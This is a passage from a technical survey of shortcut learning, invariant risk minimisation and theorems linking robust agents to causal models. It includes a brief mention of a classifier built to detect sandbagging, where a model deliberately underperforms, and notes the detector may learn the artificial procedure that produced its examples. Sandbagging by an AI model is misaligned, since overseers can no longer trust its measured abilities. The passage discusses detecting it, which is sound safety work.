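Suppose every example has two features that both indicate the correct label, and the loss includes a standard penalty on large weights, 0.05 times the sum of their squares. If both features have strength 1, each contributes 1.06 to the output for the correct label at the end of training. If we raise the first feature's strength to 3, the second contributes only 0.34, because the stronger feature removes most of the remaining error and the penalty then keeps the second feature's weight small.

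*Gradient Starvation* (2020) defines one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that starvation occurs when two features of unequal strength overlap slightly in the examples they appear in. The proof covers two-class classification by networks so wide that their output is approximately a linear function of their parameters.

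The paper also gives an example outside those limits, in which a network with 500 hidden units learned to separate two interlocking groups of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network used both coordinates and learned a curved boundary. When the groups were slightly further apart, so that a straight line just fitted between them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard forms of regularisation did not restore the curved boundary. A penalty on the squared size of the outputs did, because it stops the network from becoming ever more confident based on one feature. If the dominant feature also holds in the test data, however, starvation can help by keeping weaker features from causing overfitting.

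Gradient descent can settle on an easy feature even when a harder one would be more accurate without any distribution shift. Shah and colleagues trained networks of six sizes on data with a linear feature that allowed at most 95% accuracy and 7-slab features that each allowed 100%. The networks scored 94% to 95% on new data and relied only on the linear feature, even after a search over learning rates, batch sizes, momentum and weight decay. Examples that the easy feature gets wrong still strongly influence training, but the networks had evidently memorised most of them instead of learning the slabs, since they scored between 98.4% and 99.9% on the training data.

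### What the network encodes but does not use

These experiments measured a network's output, but a feature that doesn't affect the output may still be present inside the network. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) looked for such features in the internal activations.

One study trained networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds using Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. The background matches the bird in all but 240 of the 4,795 training pictures. The researchers scored the networks by worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the combination of bird and background that a network handles worst. They then replaced the backgrounds with plain grey and tested the same networks again.

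| How often background matched bird in training | Worst-group accuracy, normal backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

A network that had never seen a picture with a mismatched bird and background got most of the worst group wrong. Yet it could recognise birds almost as well as a network trained only on pictures with grey backgrounds, which scored 95.5%. The first network's output was close to the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone, and in mismatched pictures the background often outweighed the bird.

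These networks had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, so they may have been able to recognise birds before they saw Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on two-part pictures like those of Shah and colleagues. The top half was a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom half always determined the label and, depending on the version, showed a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck. When the top half also matched the label in every training picture, worst-group accuracy was 0%. A probe trained on the network's last internal features, using pictures in which the halves were unrelated, recovered the bottom half with high accuracy for digits and clothing, but not for cars and trucks. When the top half matched the label in 99% or 95% of the training pictures, the probe did nearly as well in all three versions as a network trained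 on the bottom half alone.

Exceptions to the shortcut thus helped more here than in the 7-slab experiment, probably because the clothing task is easier. A clothing photograph offers many partial clues that a network can learn gradually, while seven alternating bands offer almost none.

If the network already represents the stable feature, it can be repaired by retraining only the last layer. Kirichenko and colleagues did this with a small set of pictures in which the type of bird was unrelated to the background. Their method matched or beat the best existing methods on standard benchmarks for spurious correlations. It works because the new data contain information that the original data lacked, and someone has to know which correlation to break. The forum post *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* describes a case where such data are hard to get. A classifier is meant to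 detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, but the only available examples come from an artificial procedure. The classifier may learn to recognise the procedure instead, and retraining the last layer to correct this would require genuine examples, which are unavailable.

### When the causes win

When features compete, the stronger one can also be the cause. In *Strong Correlations Induce Cause Only Predictions in Transformer Training*, Zhang, Zhang and Fang (2026) proved that gradient descent can lead a simplified transformer to rely almost entirely on causes and suppress effects. They call this correlation crowding-out, and it depends on the causal features correlating strongly with one another.

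Occupation means that weights aligned with the dominant causal direction grow quickly while weights in other directions stay small. In the regression example with one cause, *C*, and one effect, *E*, the effect's weight initially grows twice as fast as the cause's because *E* has twice the covariance with *Y*. If ten nearly identical copies replace *C*, each copy's weight initially grows as fast as *C*'s did, so their combined weight grows ten times as fast as *C*'s did and five times as fast as the effect's. If training starts from zero and takes small steps, the copies' combined weight rises to 0.73 while the effect's weight is still 0.27.

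In ordinary regression, this lead does not last. The remaining error contains the noise in *Y*, and only *E* carries information about that noise. The weight on the causes therefore falls back to 0.2, and the weight on the effect climbs to 0.8. The causes keep the larger weight only if something prevents the effect's weight from climbing.

In Zhang and colleagues' transformer, crowding-out happens through attention. A function called softmax turns attention scores into weights that add up to 1, so one input can gain weight only if others lose it. During crowding-out, the scores come to favour the causal inputs and suppress the effects. Softmax also makes this hard to reverse. With two inputs whose weights are *p* and 1 − *p*, the gradient that reaches the scores is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). This is 0.25 for an even split and 0.0099 when one input has 99% of the weight, about 25 times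 smaller.

*Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (Varre, Rofin and Flammarion, 2026) reports a related tendency in a model that multiplies a learned matrix by a softmax. Gradient descent with infinitely small steps drives the model towards low-entropy solutions, in which a few items hold most of the softmax weight. This concentration does not depend on whether the favoured items are causes.

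Zhang and colleagues' proof uses data from a minimal causal chain and requires what they call a Dominant-coordinate condition, which characterises when crowding-out arises. Under this condition, they guarantee both the path of training and the predictor's accuracy on new data. They also demonstrate the process in simulations and on real vision and language examples. The result refutes any general claim that standard training must end in shortcuts. But it doesn't cover datasets in which the causes are weak or unrelated to each other, as in the regression with a single cause. If ten correlated effects competed with one cause, occupation would presumably favour the effects. Ignoring effects also makes a model less accurate for as long as conditions stay the same. In the regression example, a model that used only causes would have five times the error.

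The training data can change which feature a model learns, even when the task stays the same. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) analyses a single-layer transformer that has to find an earlier occurrence of a trigger word and copy the word that followed it. If the occurrences are always the same distance apart, the model can copy from a fixed position without looking for the trigger. Varying the distance discourages this shortcut by weakening the positional signal. Using more distinct trigger words encourages the shortcut by weakening the signal for the general rule.

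### Rewarding only the final answer

Developers train many reasoning models by reinforcement learning that rewards a correct final answer, whatever steps led to it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, argue that this favours shortcuts. Their argument describes each problem by a causal feature *C*, here the logical structure that determines the answer, and a shortcut feature *S*, such as a familiar phrase or variable name. It rests on two assumptions:

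- in training, once we know *S*, knowing *C* adds nothing to the prediction of the reward;
- *S* is much easier to learn than *C*.

So a model using only *S* can earn as much reward as one that reasons. Chen and colleagues infer that training will tend towards such a model because it is easier to reach. They derive a lower bound on its error after a distribution shift, (1 − η)δ, where η is the share of problem types for which the shortcut still works and δ is the least average loss on the rest. If η = 0.8 and δ = 0.5, the error is at least 0.1. The formula does not include the number of training examples.

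The bound is valid for a model that uses only the shortcut, but it can't show that outcome rewards produce such a model. That claim depends on the assumptions. The first requires the shortcut to do as well as reasoning on essentially the whole training set, so a varied set of problems can violate it. The second concerns how hard a feature is to learn, which Chen and colleagues measure from random starting weights, whereas reinforcement learning usually starts from a language model that may already have some ability to reason. They acknowledge that the predicted effect may weaken if the causal mechanism is comparatively simple.

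The experiment compared models trained with rewards for the final answer to models trained with rewards for each step. It used 472 problems from the MATH benchmark, each in its original form and in a version with altered rules, such as performing addition before multiplication.

| Model | Final-answer reward: standard rules | Final-answer reward: altered rules | Step reward: standard rules | Step reward: altered rules |
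|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 68.0% | 38.1% | 69.9% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.2% | 43.6% | 81.1% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 46.4% | 22.0% | 47.8% | 36.8% |

Step rewards have a large and consistent advantage under altered rules. However, the shortcut in this experiment is the ordinary order of operations, which the models had learned in pretraining. Without scores from before the reinforcement learning, we can't tell whether outcome rewards created the habit, strengthened it or only failed to remove it. Chen and colleagues also suggest that larger models may rely more on memorised shortcuts, since the gap between standard and altered rules was 29.9 points for the smaller Qwen model and 35.6 for the larger. But the larger model did better under both sets of rules, and each kept about 55% of its standard accuracy when the rules changed.

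The team also trained probes to read the altered operation from the models' activations. For models trained with final-answer rewards, probe accuracy stayed near chance in every layer, while for those trained with step rewards it improved in the deeper layers. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that outcome training keeps the causal information out of the representation, which would be a more serious failure than the one in Waterbirds. Yet models trained on final answers sometimes restated the new rule correctly and then calculated by the old one, so the rule was available to them in those cases even if it did not control the calculation. The probe results also come from a single run for each model.

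Chang and Geng point out that a reward can't favour either causal or correlational reasoning if it is the same for both. Outcome rewards would have this problem even if the true causal graph were the easiest one to learn.

Reinforcement learning on final answers can also reduce reliance on shortcuts. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) followed models through training with verifiable rewards, which come from automatically checking the answer. Its proxy for shortcut use was the relative difference in accuracy between the Math500 problems and a modified set, Math500-Noop. For models first trained on worked examples, this difference fell from 39% to about 17% over 2,000 steps, while a separate measure of whether the written reasoning caused the answer improved. This doesn't prove that one change caused the other, but the fall is hard to reconcile with a general rule that outcome rewards entrench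 shortcuts. Chen and colleagues' first assumption suggests a possible reason, which is that a model loses reward by using a shortcut that gives wrong answers on enough of the training problems.

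## Training across environments and what robust behaviour implies

Data from several environments can separate a cause from a shortcut, because changing conditions usually alters some mechanisms and leaves others alone. In the earlier example, virus exposure *C* affects the severity of the illness *Y*, and doctors choose the drug dose *E* in response. At hospital A, *C* has variance 1 and the noise in *E* has variance 0.25, as before. Hospital B serves a more varied population, so *C* has variance 2, and its doctors choose doses less consistently, so the noise in *E* has variance 1. The virus acts the same way in both hospitals, with *Y* := *C* + noise of variance 1.

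We can now fit the best linear prediction of *Y* at each hospital separately, using each possible set of inputs.

| Inputs | Best prediction at A | Error at A | Best prediction at B | Error at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| *C* | *C* | 1 | *C* | 1 |
| *E* | 0.89*E* | 0.22 | 0.75*E* | 0.75 |
| *C* and *E* | 0.2*C* + 0.8*E* | 0.2 | 0.5*C* + 0.5*E* | 0.5 |

Only the prediction from *C* has the same formula and the same error at both hospitals. It depends only on the equation for *Y*, which both hospitals share. Every prediction that uses *E* also depends on how consistently the doctors choose doses.

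Ordinary training discards this evidence by pooling the data. With equal numbers of patients from A and B, the best single predictor is 0.38*C* + 0.62*E*. Its average error is 0.38, compared with 1 for *C* alone, so the pooled loss does not show that *E* is the less dependable input.

### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this comparison into a statistical method. They assume that, once we know all the direct causes of *Y*, the distribution of *Y* is the same in every environment. This holds if the environments differ only by interventions on variables other than *Y* and no hidden variable confounds *Y* with its causes. The method has three steps:

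1. For every subset of the variables, test whether the regression of *Y* on that subset has the same coefficients and the same spread of errors in all environments.
2. Discard the subsets that fail.
3. Report only the variables that appear in every surviving subset.

For the two hospitals, only the subset {*C*} survives, so the method reports *C*.

The method guarantees a limit on how often it reports false causes. If each test wrongly rejects an invariant subset at most 5% of the time, the set of true causes survives with at least 95% probability, and whenever it survives, step 3 reports only variables in that set. The researcher doesn't need to know which variables the change of environment affected.

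However, the method often identifies no causes. If hospital B differed from A only in its dosing, *Y* would have a variance of 2 at both hospitals. The empty subset would then pass the test alongside {*C*}, and the two subsets share no variables. With a single environment the result is always empty, in line with the limits on observational data. Peters and colleagues give an example from gene-knockout experiments. The activity of the gene YMR321C varied more when experimenters had disabled other genes than when they had not, which rules out the empty subset. Given the activity of another gene, YPL273W, the difference was no longer significant. The method would therefore identify YPL273W as a cause of YMR321C's activity, unless some subset without YPL273W also passes, in which case it would identify no causes.

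A researcher with only one dataset can create environments by splitting it. Peters and colleagues show that the guarantee still holds if the split uses a variable that *Y* doesn't affect, such as one recorded before *Y*. Splitting the patients by dose would invalidate the guarantee, because the dose depends on severity, and selecting on an effect of *Y* distorts the relation between *Y* and its causes.

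Testing every subset also takes a lot of computation, since even twenty variables have 1,048,576 subsets. An image has many thousands of pixels, and no single pixel is a plausible cause of the label.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, adapted the idea to neural networks, which compute their own features. Their motivating example is a classifier that tells cows from camels by the landscape. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on green pasture and 90% in another's, the link between cows and grass is strong in both countries, but its strength varies, which is a reason to distrust it. They also point out that researchers often destroy such evidence by shuffling their data. The handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset came from different writers under different conditions, but its creators shuffled them so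 that the training and test sets would contain similar mixtures.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for a representation Φ, a function that computes features from the input, such that one and the same classifier *w* on top of those features is the best possible in every training environment. Finding the best classifier for each environment inside every training step would be slow. The practical version therefore fixes *w* at 1, lets Φ produce the prediction itself, and minimises

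Σₑ [ *R*ᵉ(Φ) + λ ‖∇*w* *R*ᵉ(*w*·Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at *w* = 1.

Here *R*ᵉ is the average loss in environment *e*, and the sum runs over the training environments. The gradient measures how quickly the loss in that environment would change if we scaled all the predictions slightly up or down. If scaling would lower the loss, the predictor is not the best one for that environment, and the objective adds a penalty. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to accuracy.

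In the hospital example, the pooled predictor 0.38*C* + 0.62*E* has a slope of −0.28 at A, where larger predictions would reduce the error, and 0.28 at B, where smaller ones would. The only linear predictors with a slope of zero at both hospitals are *C* and the constant 0. The errors across the two hospitals total 2 for *C* and 5 for the constant, so the best solution approaches *C* as λ grows.

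IRM also gives an answer in some cases where the invariant causal prediction method of Peters and colleagues can't. If only the dosing differs between the hospitals, both *C* and the constant 0 are invariant, and IRM selects *C* because it predicts better. If the noise in *Y* differs, the errors of the true causal prediction also differ, so invariant causal prediction rejects it. IRM still selects *C* because it remains the best prediction in each hospital.

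In "Invariant Risk Minimization", Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, for linear representations, a predictor that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all environments, provided that the training environments are numerous and varied enough. The number required grows with the number of inputs, though two environments were often enough in their experiments. They could not prove a similar theorem for nonlinear representations.

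### The coloured digits

The best-known test of IRM uses coloured versions of the MNIST digits. The experimenters label the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flip a random 25% of the labels. A model that recognises every digit by its shape therefore predicts the label correctly 75% of the time. The experimenters then colour each digit red or green according to its label, with a different share of exceptions in each environment.

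| Environment | Share of exceptions | Accuracy using colour only | Accuracy using shape only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 20% | 80% | 75% |
| Training 2 | 10% | 90% | 75% |
| Test | 90% | 10% | 75% |

Colour predicts the label with 80% accuracy in one training environment and 90% in the other. Shape allows only 75%, so ordinary training favours colour. The change in colour's accuracy between the two environments is the evidence against relying on it. In the test environment, a network with ordinary training scored about 17%, while one trained with invariant risk minimization (IRM) scored about 67%, not far below the limit for shape.

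This was a favourable case because the experimenters knew which feature was unstable, the two training environments differed only in that feature, and the test reversed it.

### Why the method lost ground

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski analysed IRM on a simple model with stable and unstable features. They showed that, for linear predictors, IRM can fail unless there are more training environments than unstable features. With fewer environments, a predictor can lower its loss by combining the unstable features so that their changes cancel in every training environment. They also constructed a nonlinear predictor that very nearly satisfies the IRM objective in training but behaves like an ordinarily trained one in any test environment that is different enough, which is where IRM was supposed to help.

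*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) added a simple setting in which IRM selects an invariant predictor that generalises worse than another invariant predictor. IRM chooses between them by their loss in the training environments, and the best one there may not be the best elsewhere. The paper also shows that a predictor can be invariant for the full population but not for a finite sample. With 100 patients from each hospital, for example, the estimated weight on *C* would typically be off by about 0.1 at A and 0.07 at B. Under a strict penalty, that sampling error would count against the true cause.

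Two of IRM's inventors, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, challenged it on practical grounds in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, also from 2020. They compared ordinary training on pooled data with methods designed for multiple environments, including IRM, on seven datasets, and tuned every method with equal care. Ordinary training matched the best of the multi-environment methods. They also argued that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose settings such as λ without looking at the test environment, since a developer who could look there would already know which correlation would break.

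In *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt later questioned whether models should use only causal features on typical data. They examined 16 prediction tasks with tabular data on subjects such as health, employment and education. In every task, models that used all the available features were more accurate than models restricted to causal ones, both in the original domain and in new ones.

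The hospital example suggests why, since using the dose hurts only if the doctors' consistency changes a lot. At B, the best predictor from A still has an error of 0.68, compared with 1 for *C* alone. In 2025 Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues argued in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the test environments in most popular benchmarks also change the unstable correlations too little to hurt a model that relies on them. Such benchmarks can't show whether removing the correlations would help.

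This partly explains IRM's poor benchmark results, but it doesn't answer the theoretical objections. The basic idea is still useful as a source of evidence, because a relation that changes between environments is not a fixed mechanism from causes to target. Turning that evidence into a training penalty for a large network is still unreliable. When developers already know the shortcut, they can more simply retrain the last layer on data where the shortcut doesn't predict the target.

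### From robust behaviour back to a causal model

IRM trains a model for invariance in the hope that its predictions will be robust. Richens and Everitt instead asked what must be true of an agent that is already robust.

They measure robustness by regret, which is how much less expected utility an agent gets than the best possible policy would get in the same conditions. A policy is a rule that assigns a decision to each observation. If the best policy would get 10 units of utility on average and the agent gets 9, the agent's regret is 1. For a classifier, utility can be the negative of the loss, so regret is its excess loss over the best classifier for the same environment.

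The conditions change through local interventions. Each one alters a variable by a rule that refers only to that variable, such as fixing its value, adding a constant to it, or swapping yes and no. A mixture of two interventions applies one with probability *q* and the other with probability 1 − *q*. The agent knows which change has occurred, which makes its task easier. If the changes were unannounced, it would still need all the knowledge it needs here.

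Their first theorem concerns an agent with zero regret under every mixture of local interventions. For almost all decision problems, the agent's policies determine the causal graph over all the variables that influence the utility, together with their probabilities. Their second theorem shows that if the agent has some regret, its policies determine an approximate causal model. When the regret is small, the errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to it. Conversely, a third theorem shows that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find low-regret policies.

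"Almost all" excludes finely balanced cases, as it does in the causal hierarchy theorem. For example, a variable might affect only the spread of outcomes, not their average. It would then never change which decision is best, so we could learn nothing about it from the agent's decisions.

The result doesn't conflict with the limits on what can be learned from observational data, because the agent's policies under interventions are themselves a kind of interventional information. It is still surprising that these policies, each of which concerns a single decision, together determine the causal relations among variables the agent may never observe.

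### Finding the point where the decision flips

The proof works by finding situations in which two decisions are equally good. In a simplified version of one of Richens and Everitt's examples, a doctor has to decide whether to give everybody on a ward a painkiller. Patients may have disease *X*, disease *Y* or both. Nobody can observe the diseases directly, but treatments can remove them. The painkiller benefits a patient with *Y* by 3 units, but its side effects harm a patient without *Y* by 1 unit.

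We want to know how common *Y* is once everybody has been cured of *X*. The doctor knows this but will only tell us what they would prescribe. Suppose the true figure is 40%. Under do(*X* = 0), the painkiller is worth 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 units on average, so the doctor prescribes it. If we cure *Y* as well, the painkiller is worth −1, so the doctor doesn't prescribe it.

We can mix the two interventions by giving each patient only the cure for *X* with probability *q* and both cures with probability 1 − *q*. The painkiller is then worth 0.6*q* − (1 − *q*) on average, which is negative when *q* is below 0.625 and positive when it is above. We can find the value of *q* where the decision flips by asking for decisions at many values, without knowing the 40% in advance. If *p* is the unknown rate of *Y*, the painkiller's value under do(*X* = 0) is 4*p* − 1, and its average value under the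 mixture is zero when *p* = 1/(4*q*). A flip at *q* = 0.625 therefore gives *p* = 0.4.

Repeating the procedure for a ward where everybody has *X* might give a flip at *q* = 0.357, and so a rate of 70%. Forcing *X* to change then moves the rate of *Y* from 40% to 70%, so *X* must be a cause of *Y*. Outside finely balanced cases, equal rates would mean that *X* is not a cause of *Y*. The full proof extends this to any finite number of variables, starting with those that directly affect the utility and working backwards through their causes.

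Regret makes the flip a less precise measure of *p*. A doctor who tolerates a loss of 0.1 units could switch anywhere between *q* = 0.5625 and *q* = 0.6875, which corresponds to estimates of *p* between 0.44 and 0.36. That range is narrow enough to distinguish 40% from 70%, but not 40% from 42%. An agent with some regret can therefore be ignorant of weak causal effects. Richens and Everitt's procedure draws an arrow only when the possible ranges don't overlap, so it can miss weak arrows but doesn't add false ones.

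They tried a version of the procedure on 1,000 environments, each with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables. They chose the direction of the arrow between the variables, the probabilities and the utilities at random. When they allowed a regret of up to 30% of the original difference in value between the two decisions, the procedure still found the right causal structure in about 90% of the environments, compared with the 50% expected from guessing the arrow's direction.

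The experiment used simulated agents, not trained networks. The researchers calculated the best decision in each situation, then let the agent choose at random whenever the worse decision also met the regret limit. The experiment therefore supports the claim that one can extract a causal model from a robust agent, but it is not evidence that gradient descent produces robust agents.

### How much the theorem demands

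The theorem requires robustness to interventions on every variable in the environment, including hidden ones. Hardly any tests of neural networks come close to this. A digit classifier that ignores colour, for instance, is robust to only one kind of change. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer changes still contain some causal knowledge, though less than a full causal model.

How the agent adapts also matters. In the paper's version of the painkiller example, the doctor may find the best policy for each changed ward by trial and error. The policies would still determine the causal model, but the doctor could have got the information from the new trials instead of knowing it beforehand. The stronger conclusion, that the agent has already learned a causal model, applies when it adapts without retraining, using only what it knows and a description of the change.

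Even then, the conclusion is about what the policy contains, not how the agent stores or uses it. A giant table listing the best decision for every mixture of interventions would satisfy the theorem. One could reconstruct the causal graph from the table by finding where the best decision changes, even though no part of the table looks like a graph. The reconstruction also requires knowing the utility function and which variables exist.

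The proofs cover only decisions that don't affect the environment variables the utility depends on. For example, they cover classifying an X-ray, because the label doesn't change the patient's lungs. Steering a robot does affect such variables, as do most other reinforcement learning tasks, so the proofs don't cover them. Richens and Everitt expect the theorems to extend to these cases, since the restriction mainly simplifies the proofs.

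The theorem is useful as a limit on what training can achieve, but it doesn't supply a training method. An agent that earns rewards across many environments has an incentive to learn a causal model, but it can't learn one that its training data leave undetermined. If the data can't distinguish *X* → *Y* from *Y* → *X*, no algorithm, whatever its architecture, can guarantee low regret under all interventions on *X* and *Y*. Richens and Everitt describe this as a causal discovery problem hidden inside the problem of adapting to new conditions.

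Data from the new conditions can help even without labels. Suppose a classifier predicts a disease *Y* from a symptom *X*, and an intervention changes how common the disease is. If the symptom also becomes more or less common, the disease must be a cause of the symptom. Unlabelled patient records from the changed environment could reveal this.

### Agents that pursue goals

Agents that act on their environment need a separate analysis, because their actions change what happens next. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies an environment with finitely many states, where each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability. The agent sees the state exactly and can eventually get from any state to any other. The world model to be recovered is the table of these transition probabilities.

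Here the agent has to adapt to new goals instead of new mechanisms. A goal can be a sequence of steps, such as reaching one room and then another, and its depth is the number of steps. A goal can also allow several alternative sequences, and the agent succeeds if it completes any one of them. The analogue of regret is a failure rate δ. An agent with failure rate δ succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent on every goal up to depth *n*.

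Richens and colleagues proved that the policy of such an agent determines every transition probability *P* with an error of at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For *P* = 0.5, an agent with δ = 0 and *n* = 51 gives an error of at most 0.1. An agent that succeeds only half as often as the best possible one gives the same accuracy if it can handle goals of depth 101. Success at long goals is therefore evidence of a good model, even when the agent often fails. The bound is less informative for rare events. For *P* = 0.01, with δ = 0 and *n* = 51, the error can be as large as 0.02, twice the probability, so the agent need not know much about such events.

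The proof again uses the point where the agent's choice flips. Suppose a robot's attempt to open a stiff door succeeds 30% of the time. We ask it to try the door 100 times and to commit, through its first action, to either "at most *k* successes" or "more than *k* successes". A competent robot commits to more than *k* when *k* is small and to at most *k* when *k* is large. It switches near *k* = 30, so we can infer the 30% success rate from its choices.

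An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action does not need a model of its environment's transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues proved this by constructing such an agent that is optimal whatever those probabilities are, so its behaviour carries no information about them. Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem, from 1970, has a related weakness, because a controller that takes the same action in every state can satisfy it. People often quote the theorem as proof that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it.

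The team also tested the extraction on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, using longer records to produce more capable agents. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about the failure rate. Even so, as the agents mastered deeper goals, the average error of the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, the same rate as in the theorem. Average competence may be enough for the extraction to work in practice, at least in small environments.

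### Transitions without causes

A table of transition probabilities shows what each action leads to, but it need not determine the causal relations between variables within a state. Suppose a robot can press a button that runs a pump. The state consists of the water level in a tank and the reading on a gauge, and both rise after each press. The table is compatible with either the level moving the gauge or the gauge moving the level, and a robot that can act only through the button plans equally well in both cases.

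The difference would matter if somebody held the gauge's needle still. Doing so changes the mechanisms rather than the goal, so the 2024 theorems apply and the 2025 theorem does not. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changed environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than adapting to new goals in a fixed environment.

The transition table still contains some causal information, and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) specifies how much. If the agent's choice of an action counts as an intervention, the table shows what would happen after each action, which places it on the second level of Pearl's hierarchy. Like the results of a drug trial, it is not in general enough to answer counterfactual questions, such as whether the door would have opened this time if the robot had pulled instead of pushed. The exception is an environment where each action in a given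 state has only one possible result.

### Random choices and hidden states

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent never acts at random, sees the whole state, and is competent at every goal up to a certain depth. Two papers from 2026 relax these assumptions.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that randomise, provided that δ is below one half. The limit is needed because, on an either-or goal, an agent that tosses a coin between "at most *k*" and "more than *k*" always achieves at least half of the best possible success rate, yet nothing can be learned from its choices. Below that limit the error still shrinks like 1/√*n*, though the guarantee is weaker than for an agent that doesn't randomise. Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals suffice for agents that don't randomise. If every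 goal offers a choice between only two sequences, the error shrinks faster, in proportion to (log *n*)/*n*.

Nayebi assumes a limit on an agent's average regret over a set of test goals, instead of competence at every goal. This is closer to how developers evaluate real systems, and it also covers agents that randomise. However, the guarantee covers only the average error of the recovered transition table, so individual entries may be badly wrong.

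Hidden states are harder to handle because different states can look the same to the agent. Nayebi offers the agent bets about future observations. Suppose a robot stands in a corridor that looks the same whether it came from the left or the right, but the next door is probably locked in one case and probably open in the other. If the robot's memory doesn't distinguish the two histories, it has to make the same bet in both cases and will do badly in at least one. To achieve low average regret, its memory must therefore distinguish them, provided that the test goals include such bets often enough.

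Simple bets don't reveal exact probabilities, because an agent should bet that the door will open whether the chance is 60% or 90%. Nayebi proved that two environments can have different probabilities but the same best decision on every such bet. To estimate the probabilities, researchers can let the agent choose between betting on the door and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. The agent should switch to the lottery when the lottery's chance of winning exceeds the chance that the door will open. With ten lotteries whose chances of winning are evenly spaced, and an agent with no regret, the typical error of the estimated probability is at most 0.05.

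Cifuentes concludes that one can recover the full transition table even if the agent can't see the state, but this seemingly stronger result depends on goals that refer to the true states. The agent can achieve such a goal without noticing. Its best plan is to make one informed choice at the start and then move at random until it has made the required number of attempts. It must know the transition probabilities to choose well, so optimal behaviour on these goals already requires knowledge of the hidden states. Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the goals refer to observations instead. For example, if every state looks the same, an agent can then be optimal without knowing any of the transition probabilities.

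## Causal graphs recovered from transformers trained to predict

Theorems about what a competent agent must know do not show that training produces such agents. Several teams have studied how transformers train, mostly on data generated from a known causal graph, and checked whether the trained network represented that graph.

For each position in a sequence, a transformer's attention layer computes a score for that position and for every earlier one. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the layer outputs the weighted average of what those positions contain. A layer can have several heads, which each compute their own scores in parallel. If all of each position's weight were on its direct causes, we could read the causal graph from the weights.

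### How prediction can lead to the graph

Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, proved that a transformer trained to predict can learn the causal graph behind one type of data. Each training sequence is a row of symbols whose positions are connected by a hidden graph, so the symbol at position 4 might depend on the one at position 2. Each position has at most one parent (direct cause), which always comes earlier. The graph is the same for every sequence, but the probability of each symbol given its parent's symbol changes. In one sequence an A might usually produce a B, and in the next a C. Every sequence ends with a random symbol, and the network has to predict which symbol it would produce.

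The network therefore has to estimate the transition probabilities from its input sequence. If the last symbol is an A, it needs to find the earlier positions whose parent was an A and count the symbols there. Two attention layers are enough to do this. The first copies each parent's symbol to its child's position, and the second finds the positions where the copied symbol matches the sequence's last symbol and averages their symbols. When every position's parent is the one before it, this circuit is an induction head, which earlier researchers had linked to language models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt.

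The loss measures only the quality of the prediction, so it is not obvious why gradient descent should find the parents. The proof shows that the gradient depends on how much information one position carries about another. The relevant measure is the chi-squared mutual information,

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = Σ P(*x*, *y*)² / (P(*x*) P(*y*)) − 1,

summed over all pairs of values. It is 0 if *X* and *Y* are independent.

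In a chain of three positions where each symbol is −1 or 1 with equal probability and matches the previous symbol 90% of the time, neighbours correlate at 0.8. The chi-squared mutual information between such variables is the square of their correlation, so neighbours score 0.64. The two ends correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and score 0.41. This is an instance of the data processing inequality, under which passing information through an intermediate step can't add to it. Everything an earlier position reveals about a child passes through the child's parent, so no earlier position is more informative than the parent.

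At the start of training, each position spreads its attention evenly. Nichani and colleagues calculated how quickly each attention score rises from there. The true parent's score rises at a rate proportional to the mutual information, which is 0.64 in the chain. The corresponding figure for the grandparent is 0.8³ ≈ 0.51, so the parent's score rises faster and stays ahead in later steps. By the end, the parent has nearly all the weight, and the remainder shrinks in proportion to 1/*T*, where *T* is the sequence length. The table of attention weights then matches the graph's adjacency matrix, which has a 1 for every arrow and 0 elsewhere, except that positions without a parent still spread their attention evenly. In effect, gradient descent carries out a version of the Chow–Liu algorithm, a 1968 method that builds a tree from pairwise mutual information.

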